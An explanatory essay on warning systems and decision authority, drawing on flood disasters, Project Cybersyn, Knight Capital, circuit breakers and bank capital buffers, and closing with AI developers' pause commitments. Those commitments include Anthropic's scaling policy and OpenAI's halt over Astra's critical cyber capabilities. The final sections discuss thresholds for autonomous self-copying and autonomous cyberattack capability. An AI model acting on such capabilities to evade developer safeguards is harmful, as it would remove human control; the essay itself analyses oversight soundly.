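Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024) studied the effects of false alarms and misses separately in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*. They had 2,000 people in Britain play a game of ten seasons, some of which brought extreme weather. In each season, players had 500 points, saw a forecast probability of extreme weather, and stated how many points they would spend on full protection. They also saw a warning if the probability was 60 per cent or more. For the first nine seasons, one group had accurate forecasts, a second had a system prone to false alarms, and a third had a system prone to misses. In the tenth season, all three groups had accurate forecasts.

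| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Prone to false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Prone to misses | 349 | 202 |

False alarms made people less responsive to a warning, but only by 25 points, even though players with the system prone to false alarms had one in nearly half of their seasons. Misses made people spend more whether or not they got a warning. The probability on the screen mattered more than past false alarms or misses, which gives some support to the idea of sending towns probabilities. However, the players could lose at most a few pounds, and nobody had to leave home.

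Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes in places with different false alarm ratios and estimated 12 to 29 per cent more deaths where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. Death counts cannot show whether people ignored warnings, so Trainor and colleagues surveyed households within a month of a tornado event and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have taken protective action.

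However, these people had hardly noticed the false alarms. On a ten-point scale, 65 per cent rated their frequency at one or two, and the rating did not predict whether someone took action. False alarms seem unlikely to reduce trust among people who do not remember them, so some other feature of those counties may be responsible. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution about the result.

Lim and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's actual false-alarm ratio and whether people took protective action during tornado warnings. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they had acted. But about 30 per cent of the sample lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. Ratios were so high almost everywhere that they may have varied too little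 for the survey to detect an effect.

It may also be better to look at how people respond to warnings than at how accurate the warnings are. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) used location data from 17 million phones to track how people responded to more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. In the spring of 2022 people moved quickly after an alert, but by late summer they moved much less. Changes in the phones' altitude gave no sign that people had switched to underground shelters, and the decline was almost the same among people who were away from home.

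The response also fell where the alerts had been more accurate, and it fell fastest where people had recently spent long periods under alert. The researchers call this alert fatigue. They estimate that the public's response prevented 35 to 45 per cent of potential civilian casualties, and that 8 to 15 per cent of the casualties that did occur could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. If they are right, an agency has to consider how many alerts it sends and how long they last, even if every one is justified.

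American tornado forecasters have raised their threshold for issuing warnings, accepting more missed tornadoes in exchange for fewer false alarms. According to Lim and colleagues, the false alarm ratio, the share of tornadoes detected and the length of notice have all fallen since 2012. James Spann, a meteorologist in Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80 per cent of warnings were false, told The Christian Science Monitor in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that he had no doubt the false alarms killed people in 2011. Whether the change saved lives depends on how much false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, which researchers still dispute.

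### AI at the hurricane center

The US National Hurricane Center, an official warning service, developed an AI model with Google DeepMind, and its forecasters began using it as guidance during the 2025 season, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Older models solve the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer, while the new ones have learned from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to another, and run much faster. Forecasters referred to DeepMind's model in many of their published discussions, particularly those on Hurricane Melissa, a Category 5 storm that killed dozens of people in the Caribbean, according to Michigan Public (2025).

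Sources disagree about how the model compares with the people who use it. Hogsett says that the official forecast is more skilful and consistent than any single model. But Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that AI models beat the official forecast of storm tracks over nearly every forecast period in 2025. DeepMind's model was ahead again in 2026 up to 6 September, according to figures from a former branch chief at the center, published in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The figures seem to favour the model, at least on tracks. On intensity, ClickOrlando's *The future of forecasting* (2026) notes that errors in the official forecasts were well above normal in 2025.

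Forecasters at the center still have to decide when to warn a coast. NOAA, the center's parent agency, makes it responsible for issuing hurricane watches and warnings. By the official definition, a warning means that forecasters expect sustained winds of at least 74 miles per hour in an area, and a watch means that such winds are possible. The definition attaches no probability to "expect", so the forecasters have to judge how sure they need to be. They would still have to make that judgement even if a model predicted tracks better than any of them. But as the model improves, they may find fewer reasons to depart from its track, and then it will largely determine the estimate on which they base their judgement.

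In November 2026, Dublin's city council began a winter pilot of an AI flood model that the engineering firm EMR Integrated Solutions had built from ten years of the council's sensor data. In trials, the model gave 13 to 21 hours' notice. According to The Irish Times' *‘The most valuable thing we can give people is time’* (2026), experienced staff will review every alert before anyone acts on it, and the council will still make all decisions about public warnings and flood protection.

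That gives the staff their own threshold for warning the public. The model has a separate threshold for alerting the staff, and in its public account of the pilot, the council doesn't say who chose it. By reviewing every alert, the staff can stop a false alarm before it reaches the public, but this doesn't help when the model misses a flood. If the model's threshold is too high, the staff will get no alert and will have to notice the flood from the river gauges.

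## Who receives a warning and who may act on it

Dublin's staff can stop a false alarm only if the model's alert reaches someone who is awake, understands it and has permission to act on it. This depends on arrangements that look like office administration, such as a duty rota, a phone list or a rule about which supervisor signs. These arrangements also allocate decision authority, often more precisely than the law that names the mayor as the decision-maker.

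### Four choices behind an alarm

Suppose a town has its flood model send alerts to a duty officer at the town hall. This gives her some control over whether anyone else finds out. If the town sends the same alert to every phone, she loses that control and each household judges the danger for itself. If the alert goes to a shared mailbox, it may be nobody's job to read it.

The town also has to decide what she may do alone. It might let her open a shelter but not order an evacuation. This division is reasonable because opening an unneeded shelter costs little, but it means that on a night when people may need to evacuate, her main task is to find the mayor, who can give the order.

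Somebody has to decide when an alert goes to a superior. If an officer chooses when to call the mayor, she also chooses which floods the mayor gets to decide about. A fixed rule, such as calling whenever the forecast water level exceeds a certain height, gives that power to whoever wrote the rule.

The town also needs a rule for alerts that no official answers. The alert can lapse, pass to a deputy after some minutes, or set off the sirens, and whoever chooses the rule decides in advance how the town will respond.

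A phone list is more likely to produce an order when the people on it can substitute for one another than when all of them must approve. If three officials each answer at night nine times out of ten, a town can get an evacuation order 99.9 per cent of the time when any one of them may give it, but only 73 per cent of the time when all three must agree. Both figures assume that the officials' absences are unrelated, which is least likely to be true on a public holiday. Substitutes also take time to reach. If each person has 20 minutes to answer before the call moves on, the third gets the warning 40 minutes late.

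### Project Cybersyn

Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile tried to design all of this together in Project Cybersyn, which ran from 1971 to 1973. The government had nationalised much of the country's industry and needed a way to manage it. An official at the state development corporation asked for help from Stafford Beer, a British researcher who applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, to management. Raúl Espejo (2022), the project's operations manager, remembers it in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* as Beer's attempt to move the economy away from its bureaucratic history.

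In each factory, an engineer drew a flowchart of production, looked for bottlenecks, and used the operators' knowledge of their machines to choose which figures to track, typically raw materials, output and absences. Every day, someone wrote the figures on a paper form, and a typist sent them by telex, a network of linked teleprinters, to a mainframe computer in Santiago.

A program there called Cyberstride compared the factory's new figures with its past ones. Output can dip on any one day for no particular reason, so with each new figure the program used Bayesian statistics to update its estimate of whether something had really changed. It raised an alert when a figure moved far enough outside its normal range.

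The factory received the warning first and had a set time to fix the problem. If it failed, the warning went to the next level up and could continue from the firm to its branch of industry, then to the sector, then to the economy as a whole. Beer called these signals "algedonic", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. Officials at the top could discuss them in an operations room with seven swivel chairs and walls of prepared charts.

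A mill that was short of cotton could therefore borrow some from a neighbour without waiting for Santiago. But a manager could not keep an alert from higher levels by ignoring it, because it moved up if nothing improved within the set interval. A longer interval gave a factory more independence. Without any interval, every bad day would have been reported to the ministry, but if the interval had been unlimited, the ministry might not have learned that a plant was failing until the shops ran out.

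Little of this ran as designed. One engineer at a time modelled each factory, and by the end the team had modelled and connected only about twenty. The historian Eden Medina gives a much larger figure. She writes that 26.7 per cent of the nationalised industries were in the system "to some degree" by May 1973, but for many of them that probably meant little more than a telex link. In a passage that the P2P Foundation quotes, Medina also says team members sometimes promised free telex installation to win over factory managers. The managers may therefore not have been eager for the rest of the system.

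The telex network was the only part of the system that the government used regularly. It proved useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike and officials used it to keep essential goods moving with about 200 trucks, by one official's account. Officials were coordinating from the centre in an emergency, so the episode is not evidence that the rule of trying to fix problems locally first would have worked. The military destroyed the operations room after the coup of September 1973.

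Espejo has defended Cybersyn against the charge of technocracy by arguing that its tools could work only in a social structure based on autonomy and coordination. He concedes that a government could use such technology to coerce people, but says this would have been a different project. Critics doubt the two are so easy to separate. The writer Evgeny Morozov argued in 2014 that Cybersyn anticipated how large technology companies monitor supply and demand in real time, and a 2008 Chilean novel depicted the finished system as a dictatorship disguised as a utopia.

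The design's escalation rule protected the factory's right to act first. However, the factory's figures went to Santiago every day whether or not anything was wrong, so that right depended on officials at the centre choosing not to look at them or not to interfere. A later government could have shortened the time the factory had to act before escalation without changing any of the machines.

### The Ahr valley, July 2021

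Germany's weather service and other forecasters issued their first warnings on 10 July 2021, according to Reinert et al. On the night of 14 July, flooding on the River Ahr killed 135 people and injured 766. Public prosecutors in Koblenz investigated the head of the Ahrweiler district and the man who led its emergency command. The state's justice minister reported their findings to parliament (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, *Sitzung des Rechtsausschusses des Landtags Rheinland-Pfalz am 23.04.2024*, 2024).

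The district sent its first alert through a warning app at 14:34. It paged the emergency command at about 15:24, but the command had no fixed rota, so chance determined who turned up. The command met at 17:40 under a volunteer fire and disaster inspector. At 19:35 a second app alert advised people to stay out of ground-floor flats.

The district head, an elected politician, had overall legal responsibility for the response. He could delegate tasks but not that responsibility, and he had set up no administrative staff to share it. He was in the command room from about 19:00 to 20:00, then kept in touch by phone and text message. When the command wanted to warn the public, it had to contact him or other absent people by phone or e-mail.

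The command recognised the danger to the towns on the lower river at about 21:00 and raised the alarm from level 4 to level 5, the highest, at about 22:04. The recommendation to clear buildings came at 23:09, more than two hours after the command had recognised the danger. It covered only the 50 metres on either side of the river.

Level 5, the "catastrophe alarm", was the highest alarm level, but its only formal consequence was to move leadership to the district, which had already taken over at 17:40. Somebody still had to decide separately to tell the people by the river.

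The prosecutors concluded that the district head had effectively withdrawn from his responsibility. They also thought his presence would probably have changed nothing, because he had no expertise in disasters and would have relied on the inspector's advice. But they held that he had a duty to be there, partly because a politically important decision could have come up at any time. In their account, the inspector already had much of the real authority, but the absence of the district head, who had the formal authority, still caused delay.

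Prosecutors closed the case in April 2024. German law allows a conviction for failing to act only if it is nearly certain that the right action would have prevented the harm. Showing that it would have reduced the risk is not enough. The command never had an accurate picture of the whole flood, partly because most emergency calls went to a control centre in Koblenz. The prosecutors' expert believed that by the time the scale was clear, a mass evacuation could no longer have succeeded and might have led to more deaths. Many residents had also heard a warning and refused to leave, or had gone back for belongings.

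Twelve people died in a home for disabled people in Sinzig. A representative of the association that ran it blamed only the late warning, according to the Bundestag's *Kurzprotokoll 48. Sitzung*, the minutes of a federal parliamentary committee. The prosecutors replied that the evacuation order for that area came between 23:30 and midnight, at least two hours before the wave, and that neither the fire crew nor the carer on site could have foreseen how fast the water would come. The two accounts are partly compatible, because two hours may be enough in principle but too little for one carer at night. The prosecutors themselves thought another half hour might have saved the residents.

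The state parliament's inquiry did not settle who was to blame. Opposition parties used its final report to renew their demand that two senior state officials resign, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Investigation Committee Ahr Flood*. If they are right, part of the failure occurred above the district level.

### Kerr County, July 2025

Four years later, the Guadalupe River in Texas rose from about ten feet to more than 37 in just over two hours. At least 135 people died across central Texas, 117 of them in Kerr County, where two more remained missing. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) established that this time the public warning went out well before the flood.

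| Time on 4 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:14 | The Weather Service sends a flash flood warning to phones in part of the county, including the community of Hunt |
| About 3:00 | The river at Hunt reaches flood stage |
| 3:39 to 3:43 | Forecasters ring the county's emergency coordinator and the sheriff's office without success |
| 4:03 | Forecasters upgrade the warning to a flash flood emergency |
| 4:22 | A first responder in Hunt asks the county to send its own phone alert |
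| 4:32 | Forecasters reach the sheriff's office |
| 5:01 or 5:34 | The county's alert goes out |
| About 5:30 | The county judge and the coordinator wake up |
| 6:19 | Forecasters reach the coordinator |

The type of warning determined whether it reached people's phones. Basic flash flood warnings do not go to phones, so the local forecast office had decided to label all of its flash flood warnings as more severe to ensure that phones received them. That gave Hunt 106 minutes' notice. At 3:33 the office issued a river flood warning for Kerrville, downstream of Hunt, but river flood warnings do not go to phones either. Kerrville's phone warning came at 5:34, 26 minutes before the flood.

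Texas law reserves evacuation orders for local officials. In Kerr County these included the county judge, who heads the county government and directs its emergency management. He was out of town, the coordinator was ill in bed, and the sheriff was asleep, according to The Texas Tribune's *Kerr County officials failed to follow certain aspects of disaster plan* (2025). Under the county's plan, the judge's powers were to pass in his absence to the county commissioners in order of seniority, and the coordinator's to the fire marshal. But a line of succession works only if someone notices that the first person is missing, and nobody was standing in for either man.

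The forecasters were awake and could strengthen the warning, but they could not order anyone to move. They wanted a report from the ground before upgrading the warning because the river's south fork has no gauge upstream of Hunt. When they could not reach the county, they relied on radar and rain gauges. It is unclear whether seeking confirmation delayed the upgrade, which came 24 minutes after the first failed call.

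The first responder in Hunt met a different obstacle. KSAT's *One month after Hill Country flooding, what have we discovered* (2025) reports that the dispatcher said a supervisor had to approve the alert. The sheriff later testified that the supervisor approved it within a minute but that it did not go out until 5:01. KSAT, a San Antonio television station, found no record of any alert before 5:34. If the sheriff is right about the approval, the approval requirement delayed the alert by no more than a minute, and the remaining delay of 38 minutes or more came after the approval.

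The Texas Legislature's *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) concludes that Kerr County officials "effectively" disregarded the state's alerts. About ten to fifteen inches of rain fell, but William Thomas, the coordinator, said in his defence that forecasts had called for one to three inches and possibly seven, with no clear sign of a catastrophe, according to Kerr County Lead's *Kerr County officials detail response to deadly July 4 flood*.

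Thomas's point is a good reason for not evacuating the valley on the evening of 3 July, but a weaker reason for having nobody on watch. Under the county's plan, that afternoon's flood watch already called for "increased readiness", such as closer monitoring, and a flash flood warning called for "high readiness", which might include evacuating low ground. Neither step depended on a forecast of disaster. However, the plan listed actions that officials "may" take and did not require them to act. In neighbouring Kendall County, the coordinator was up at midnight with an "uneasy feeling" and opened the emergency operations centre at 4 a.m., according to The Texas Tribune's *Top two Kerr County emergency officials say they were asleep* (2025). He was acting on a call from a state official as well as his unease.

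Earlier false alarms may partly explain why people stayed in bed. Kerr County Lead's *The Monster in the Canyon* (2026) reports that the 1:14 warning was the ninth for that stretch of river since 2020, and that the previous eight had passed without mass casualties. But the legislators' report counts only two flash flood warnings that applied to Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp upstream of Hunt, during the summer months from late 2007 to 1 July 2025. The two counts cover different areas and seasons, and neither shows that false alarms were a reason.

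Twenty-five children, two counsellors and the camp's co-director died. The co-director was one of two people who had stayed awake to follow the weather. At about 1:45, half an hour after the warning, he woke his son to help secure boats and equipment. He began to evacuate cabins only at about 3:00, after a guard by the river had radioed for help.

Under the camp's written plan, campers were to stay in their cabins during a flood and wait for instructions. If there was a water level at which they were to evacuate instead, only the co-director knew it. Counsellors had no phones or radios in the cabins, and nobody used the camp's loudspeakers to tell them to leave. The legislators found that everyone could have walked the short distance to higher ground between the 1:14 warning and about 3:00.

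Some counsellors led their campers out without permission, but those in the cabins where most of the victims were staying followed the plan and waited. Ordering teenagers to stay put in a storm can be reasonable, since children can drown crossing a flooded path. But under the plan, the people closest to the water had no authority to leave and no instructions for what to do if help didn't come.

### Knight Capital's unread e-mails

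On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital had 89 minutes to notice a fault that then cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) sets out these findings. Knight admitted the SEC's jurisdiction but neither admitted nor denied the other findings.

Knight had written new code for the program that sends its customers' orders to stock exchanges. A technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which was still on that server. Power Peg broke large orders into small ones and originally stopped once it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted what Power Peg had traded and did not retest the function.

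From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of Knight's staff. The e-mails named the order program and described an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed this kind of message as an alert, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. No recipient had the job of responding. Nobody acted on the e-mails, and when the market opened at 9:30 the eighth server began to send orders without stopping.

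In 45 minutes Knight made four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, all by mistake. Knight lost roughly $10 million for each minute the program ran.

Senior staff saw positions build up when the market opened. The account holding those positions had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits, raised no automatic alert and could not block orders. Staff also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Technicians therefore searched for the cause while the program kept trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

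The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses by including the e-mails in its monitoring procedures or by having a second person check the installation. The need to monitor the e-mails is easier to see in hindsight. A firm's computers produce many error messages, and a rule to investigate each one would create the same false-alarm problem that flood offices have. The lack of authority to disconnect is harder to excuse, because by 9:30 it was obvious even without the e-mails that something was badly wrong. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

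### What directors must do about warnings

Company law makes boards partly responsible for whether warnings reach them. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings them important information about the company's compliance with the law. This is called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 court ruling about a health-care company of that name.

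In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court said that directors can break this duty by completely failing to set up any system of reporting or controls, or by having one and knowingly ignoring it, including the "red flags" it raises. In both cases, the shareholders who sue have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job, and even serious carelessness does not meet that standard.

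Shareholders can sue directors for failing in their duty to try to keep themselves informed. In 2015 listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. Managers had received positive tests for the bacteria over several years, but the board had no committee for food safety and no rule about when managers had to report such results to it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' case proceed. The court found that Blue Bell's compliance with many food-safety regulations did not show that its directors had tried to keep themselves informed.

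The SolarWinds case shows how little a board can hear about a risk without its directors being held liable. In 2020 the software company disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in a product that thousands of organisations used. The board had assigned oversight of cyber risk to committees. One committee was briefed on the subject in early 2019, but shareholders alleged that the full board heard nothing about cyber risk for at least the next year and a half. The Court of Chancery dismissed their claim in 2022. It held that poor reporting from a committee to the board was not the same as having no reporting system, and that the alleged facts did not amount to bad faith. The shareholders had also failed to show that the company's weak security broke any law, and the court doubted how far directors' duty of oversight covers ordinary business risk.

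By that standard, Knight's directors would probably have been safe. Knight did break a legal rule, so its case comes closer to the duty than SolarWinds' did. But it also had a compliance department, regular reviews and a yearly report to the chief executive, and nothing in the SEC's order suggests that any director knew about the 97 e-mails.

This gives boards a mixed incentive. A warning that reaches the directors becomes a red flag that they must not knowingly ignore, but one that stops lower in the company usually creates no liability for them. *Marchand* limits the advantage of not hearing, because a board that has no way to receive warnings about a central danger can be liable for that alone. Once a reporting channel exists, however, the duty gives directors little reason to test whether warnings reach them through it.

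## Actions that a warning triggers automatically

An automatic trigger works even if every official is asleep. Kerr County's own phone alert went out no sooner than about two hours after the river at Hunt reached flood stage. If the county had tied that alert to the river gauge, phones would have rung without the delay. But nobody on duty would have decided to send the alert, so one might say the county had given up its authority over it.

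### Does anybody decide when a trigger fires?

The argument for that view is that people have authority over a decision only if they can exercise it on the case at hand. An automatic trigger takes effect before anyone can look at the case, so nobody makes the decision.

People can make decisions in advance, so the claim about the case at hand is too strong. A tenant who sets up a standing order has decided to pay her rent on the first of every month, even if she is asleep when the money leaves her account. Legislators likewise decide the tax bills of people they will never meet.

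But the claim is partly right. Suppose the tenant's building burns down and the bank keeps paying the landlord. The bank is following her instruction, but she never decided to pay rent on a building that had burned down. A decision made in advance covers only the kinds of cases the person had in mind, and she controls it only while she can cancel it.

People may or may not be able to review an action before it happens, depending on how the trigger works. Some triggers leave days to cancel the action, and others leave seconds.

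An automatic trigger usually moves authority over a decision to an earlier time, and often to another person. A mayor who inherits a siren that sounds at a set water level has less say during a storm than the predecessor who chose that level years ago. She can still change the level before the next storm if she knows what it is and has the power to do so.

### Money released by a forecast

Relief money usually arrives after a disaster, when officials can see the damage, but the Red Cross and Red Crescent have tried to send some of it earlier. Under forecast-based financing, the parties agree in advance on a sum of money, the forecast threshold that releases it and who will do what, according to the German Red Cross' *What is Forecast-based Financing?* They record the agreement in an Early Action Protocol. When the forecast reaches the threshold, the international federation's emergency fund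 releases the money automatically, as IFRC's *Forecast based Action by the DREF* (2019) explains.

A national Red Cross society writes the protocol and applies to the federation for funding. A brochure from IFRC (2022) also describes a validation committee, a stop mechanism and a new validation after a protocol is used. People can therefore reject the trigger beforehand, call off the remaining work if the forecast improves, and reconsider the threshold afterwards, but officials can no longer wait until they are sure before acting.

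In 2017, forecasts that the Brahmaputra would overflow led to cash grants for people in Bangladesh, according to the broadcaster VOA. Researchers later found that families who had received grants ate better and took on less high-interest debt than similar families who had received none. The researchers had not assigned the grants at random, so other differences between the families may explain part of the result.

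Early in 2024 the Bangladesh Red Crescent used its heatwave protocol for the first time, in Dhaka. The federation sent just under 500,000 Swiss francs to help 124,000 people, according to the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre. That is about four francs per person. When help costs so little, the cost-loss rule allows a low threshold for acting, and an unnecessary payment does little harm.

### Trains and stock markets

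Japan's high-speed railways have much less time. An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves followed by slower, destructive ones. When a seismometer on the coast or beside the track detects dangerous shaking, or predicts it from the first waves, the system cuts the power and the trains brake.

Suppose an earthquake starts 30 kilometres from a coastal seismometer and 100 kilometres from a train. The fast waves travel at about 6 kilometres per second and reach the seismometer after 5 seconds. The destructive waves travel at about 3.5 kilometres per second and reach the train after 29 seconds. That leaves at most 24 seconds to brake. A train that loses 3 km/h each second would slow from 300 km/h to 228 km/h in that time. If a controller first took ten seconds to study the alarm, the train would still be going at 258 km/h when the destructive waves arrived.

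The railway companies choose the level of shaking that stops the trains. Nobody can usefully overrule the system in those few seconds, but staff decide when the trains may start again. An unnecessary stop delays passengers, but a late one could kill them, so the companies have good reason to let a machine decide when to stop the trains.

In Japan's March 2011 earthquake, no bullet train carrying passengers derailed, although an empty test train did. Automatic braking probably helped, but the railway had also strengthened its viaducts after earlier earthquakes. A bullet train derailed in Niigata in 2004, though nobody died. It derailed because the earthquake began so close to the line that there was hardly any warning.

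Stock-market circuit breakers temporarily halt trading when share prices fall sharply. American exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987, with the approval of the SEC, the federal securities regulator. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if the fall reaches 13 per cent. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the trading day, but a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day whenever it happens. Exchange officials cannot waive a halt because a fall seems reasonable, and the exchanges need the SEC's approval to change the thresholds.

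The 7 per cent trading halt was triggered four times in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and other firms studied those days and concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The exchanges were evaluating their own rule, but their evidence came from actual halts.

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a mechanism that halted trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5 per cent and closed it for the day at 7 per cent. Because the two thresholds were so close, investors had reason to sell quickly after the first halt, before the market closed and they no longer could. The market closed early on 4 January and again on 7 January, less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening.

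Chinese officials could not stop the closures as they happened. They were able to abolish the rule within a week because the trigger had fired twice in four days and its effects were obvious. An institution may take longer to discover a fault in a trigger that fires once in twenty years.

All these systems release a modest sum of money or stop something that people can restart, whereas nobody would be able to reverse a mistaken retaliation by an automated nuclear system.

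### A guide that officials may depart from

Decision-makers can also use a formula as non-binding advice. Banks have to hold capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Since 2010, international rules have let national authorities require extra capital, called the countercyclical capital buffer, when lending grows dangerously fast. In a crisis, the authorities can lower the requirement so that banks can keep lending.

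BIS's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* sets out, in an annex, a formula that gives authorities a suggested buffer. The formula uses the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the ratio of private credit to GDP minus that ratio's long-term trend. At a gap of 2 percentage points or less, the suggested buffer is zero. At 10 points, it is 2.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. For gaps between 2 and 10 points, the Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* gives the buffer as 0.3125 × gap − 0.625, so a gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25 per cent.

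European law requires authorities to publish that figure every quarter as a benchmark, but the figure is not binding. Authorities combine it with their own judgement, an approach that an EU recommendation in the law collection Lexaris calls "guided discretion".

The authorities might want the discretion because the formula's recommended buffer can rise in a recession. Suppose a country's credit is 150 per cent of its GDP, exactly on trend, so the recommended buffer is zero. GDP then falls by a tenth while credit stays the same. The ratio rises to about 167 per cent, far more than 10 points above trend, and the recommended buffer becomes the full 2.5 per cent. A binding trigger would force banks to build up capital just when the authorities wanted them to lend.

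Under the Bundesbank's rule for this case, the previous quarter's figure applies if GDP is lower than a year earlier. But this only stops the suggested buffer from rising, and somebody still has to decide to lower the actual one. Many authorities did so when the Covid-19 pandemic began in 2020, the first time they had widely used the buffer in a downturn.

Britain has instead set its buffer above the level the formula gives. After the financial crisis its credit ratio stayed well below trend for years, so the formula gave a buffer of zero. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee nevertheless set a rate of 1 per cent before the pandemic, cut it to zero in March 2020 and later raised it to 2 per cent. It reasoned that banks should have a buffer that can be released even if the next crisis does not begin with a lending boom. Several other countries have adopted similar policies.

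The Bank for International Settlements article *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many criticisms of the gap, including problems in measuring it, but finds that it has been a robust single indicator of growing financial vulnerability across many countries and crises. This is a good reason to keep calculating the gap, but it doesn't show that authorities should follow it every quarter.

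The argument for a binding rule is that officials with discretion may do nothing during a boom, when banks and borrowers are happy. Many countries did enter 2020 with no buffer to release, but the formula's recommended buffer was also zero in many of them, so following it would not have helped there.

Officials keep the decision, but publishing the figure still limits them because it makes it hard to hide that they used their own judgement. An authority that sets 0.5 per cent when the formula gives 2 per cent has to expect questions about why.

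### AI developers' promises to stop

AI developers face a similar choice between binding themselves and keeping their discretion. Some test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and say in advance what they will do if a model has them. The developer sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and loses money if it has to stop.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each one needed. The company committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It began to loosen the thresholds in October 2024. Until then, a model that could copy itself and adapt without help would automatically have needed stricter safeguards. Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that triggered more tests.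 It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they might miss new dangers or signal danger too early.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) said the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. A laboratory trial might give a better answer, but more powerful models were available by the time one finished.

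The company's two other reasons were that governments had acted slowly and that some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one firm to achieve alone. It also worried that if it stopped and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version).

In the July version, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. Anthropic concedes in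 the policy that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They need approval from the board and a separate trust if their case depends heavily on the risks that other developers would create anyway. The policy also says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, which leaves that decision to its managers.

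According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the blog thezvi, many outsiders who follow the policy closely concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some thought that such promises from any AI company were now worthless. The critics have a point, because a promise to pause matters most when pausing is hard, and Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that it would have competitors. Its reasons may still be good, because if a pause by one company really would leave the most careless developers in charge, keeping the pledge could have made things worse.

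Anthropic showed, by rewriting the policy, that it controlled its own trigger and could change it when it had reasons to. But outsiders wanted the pledge because it would limit what Anthropic could do later. A company can't assure them of such a limit if its managers can withdraw the pledge whenever they find a good reason.

### The threshold that Astra crossed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps a rule that requires the company to "halt further development" if a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

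The 2023 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* instead allowed further development only if a model's risk score, with safeguards in place, was "high" or lower. In both the 2023 and 2025 editions, OpenAI's own staff judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Under the 2025 rules, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may act without the group. The board can reverse that decision.

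On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some Astra work that met the new requirements continued.

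OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. At first, only a small group of testers would have access for advanced cybersecurity work.

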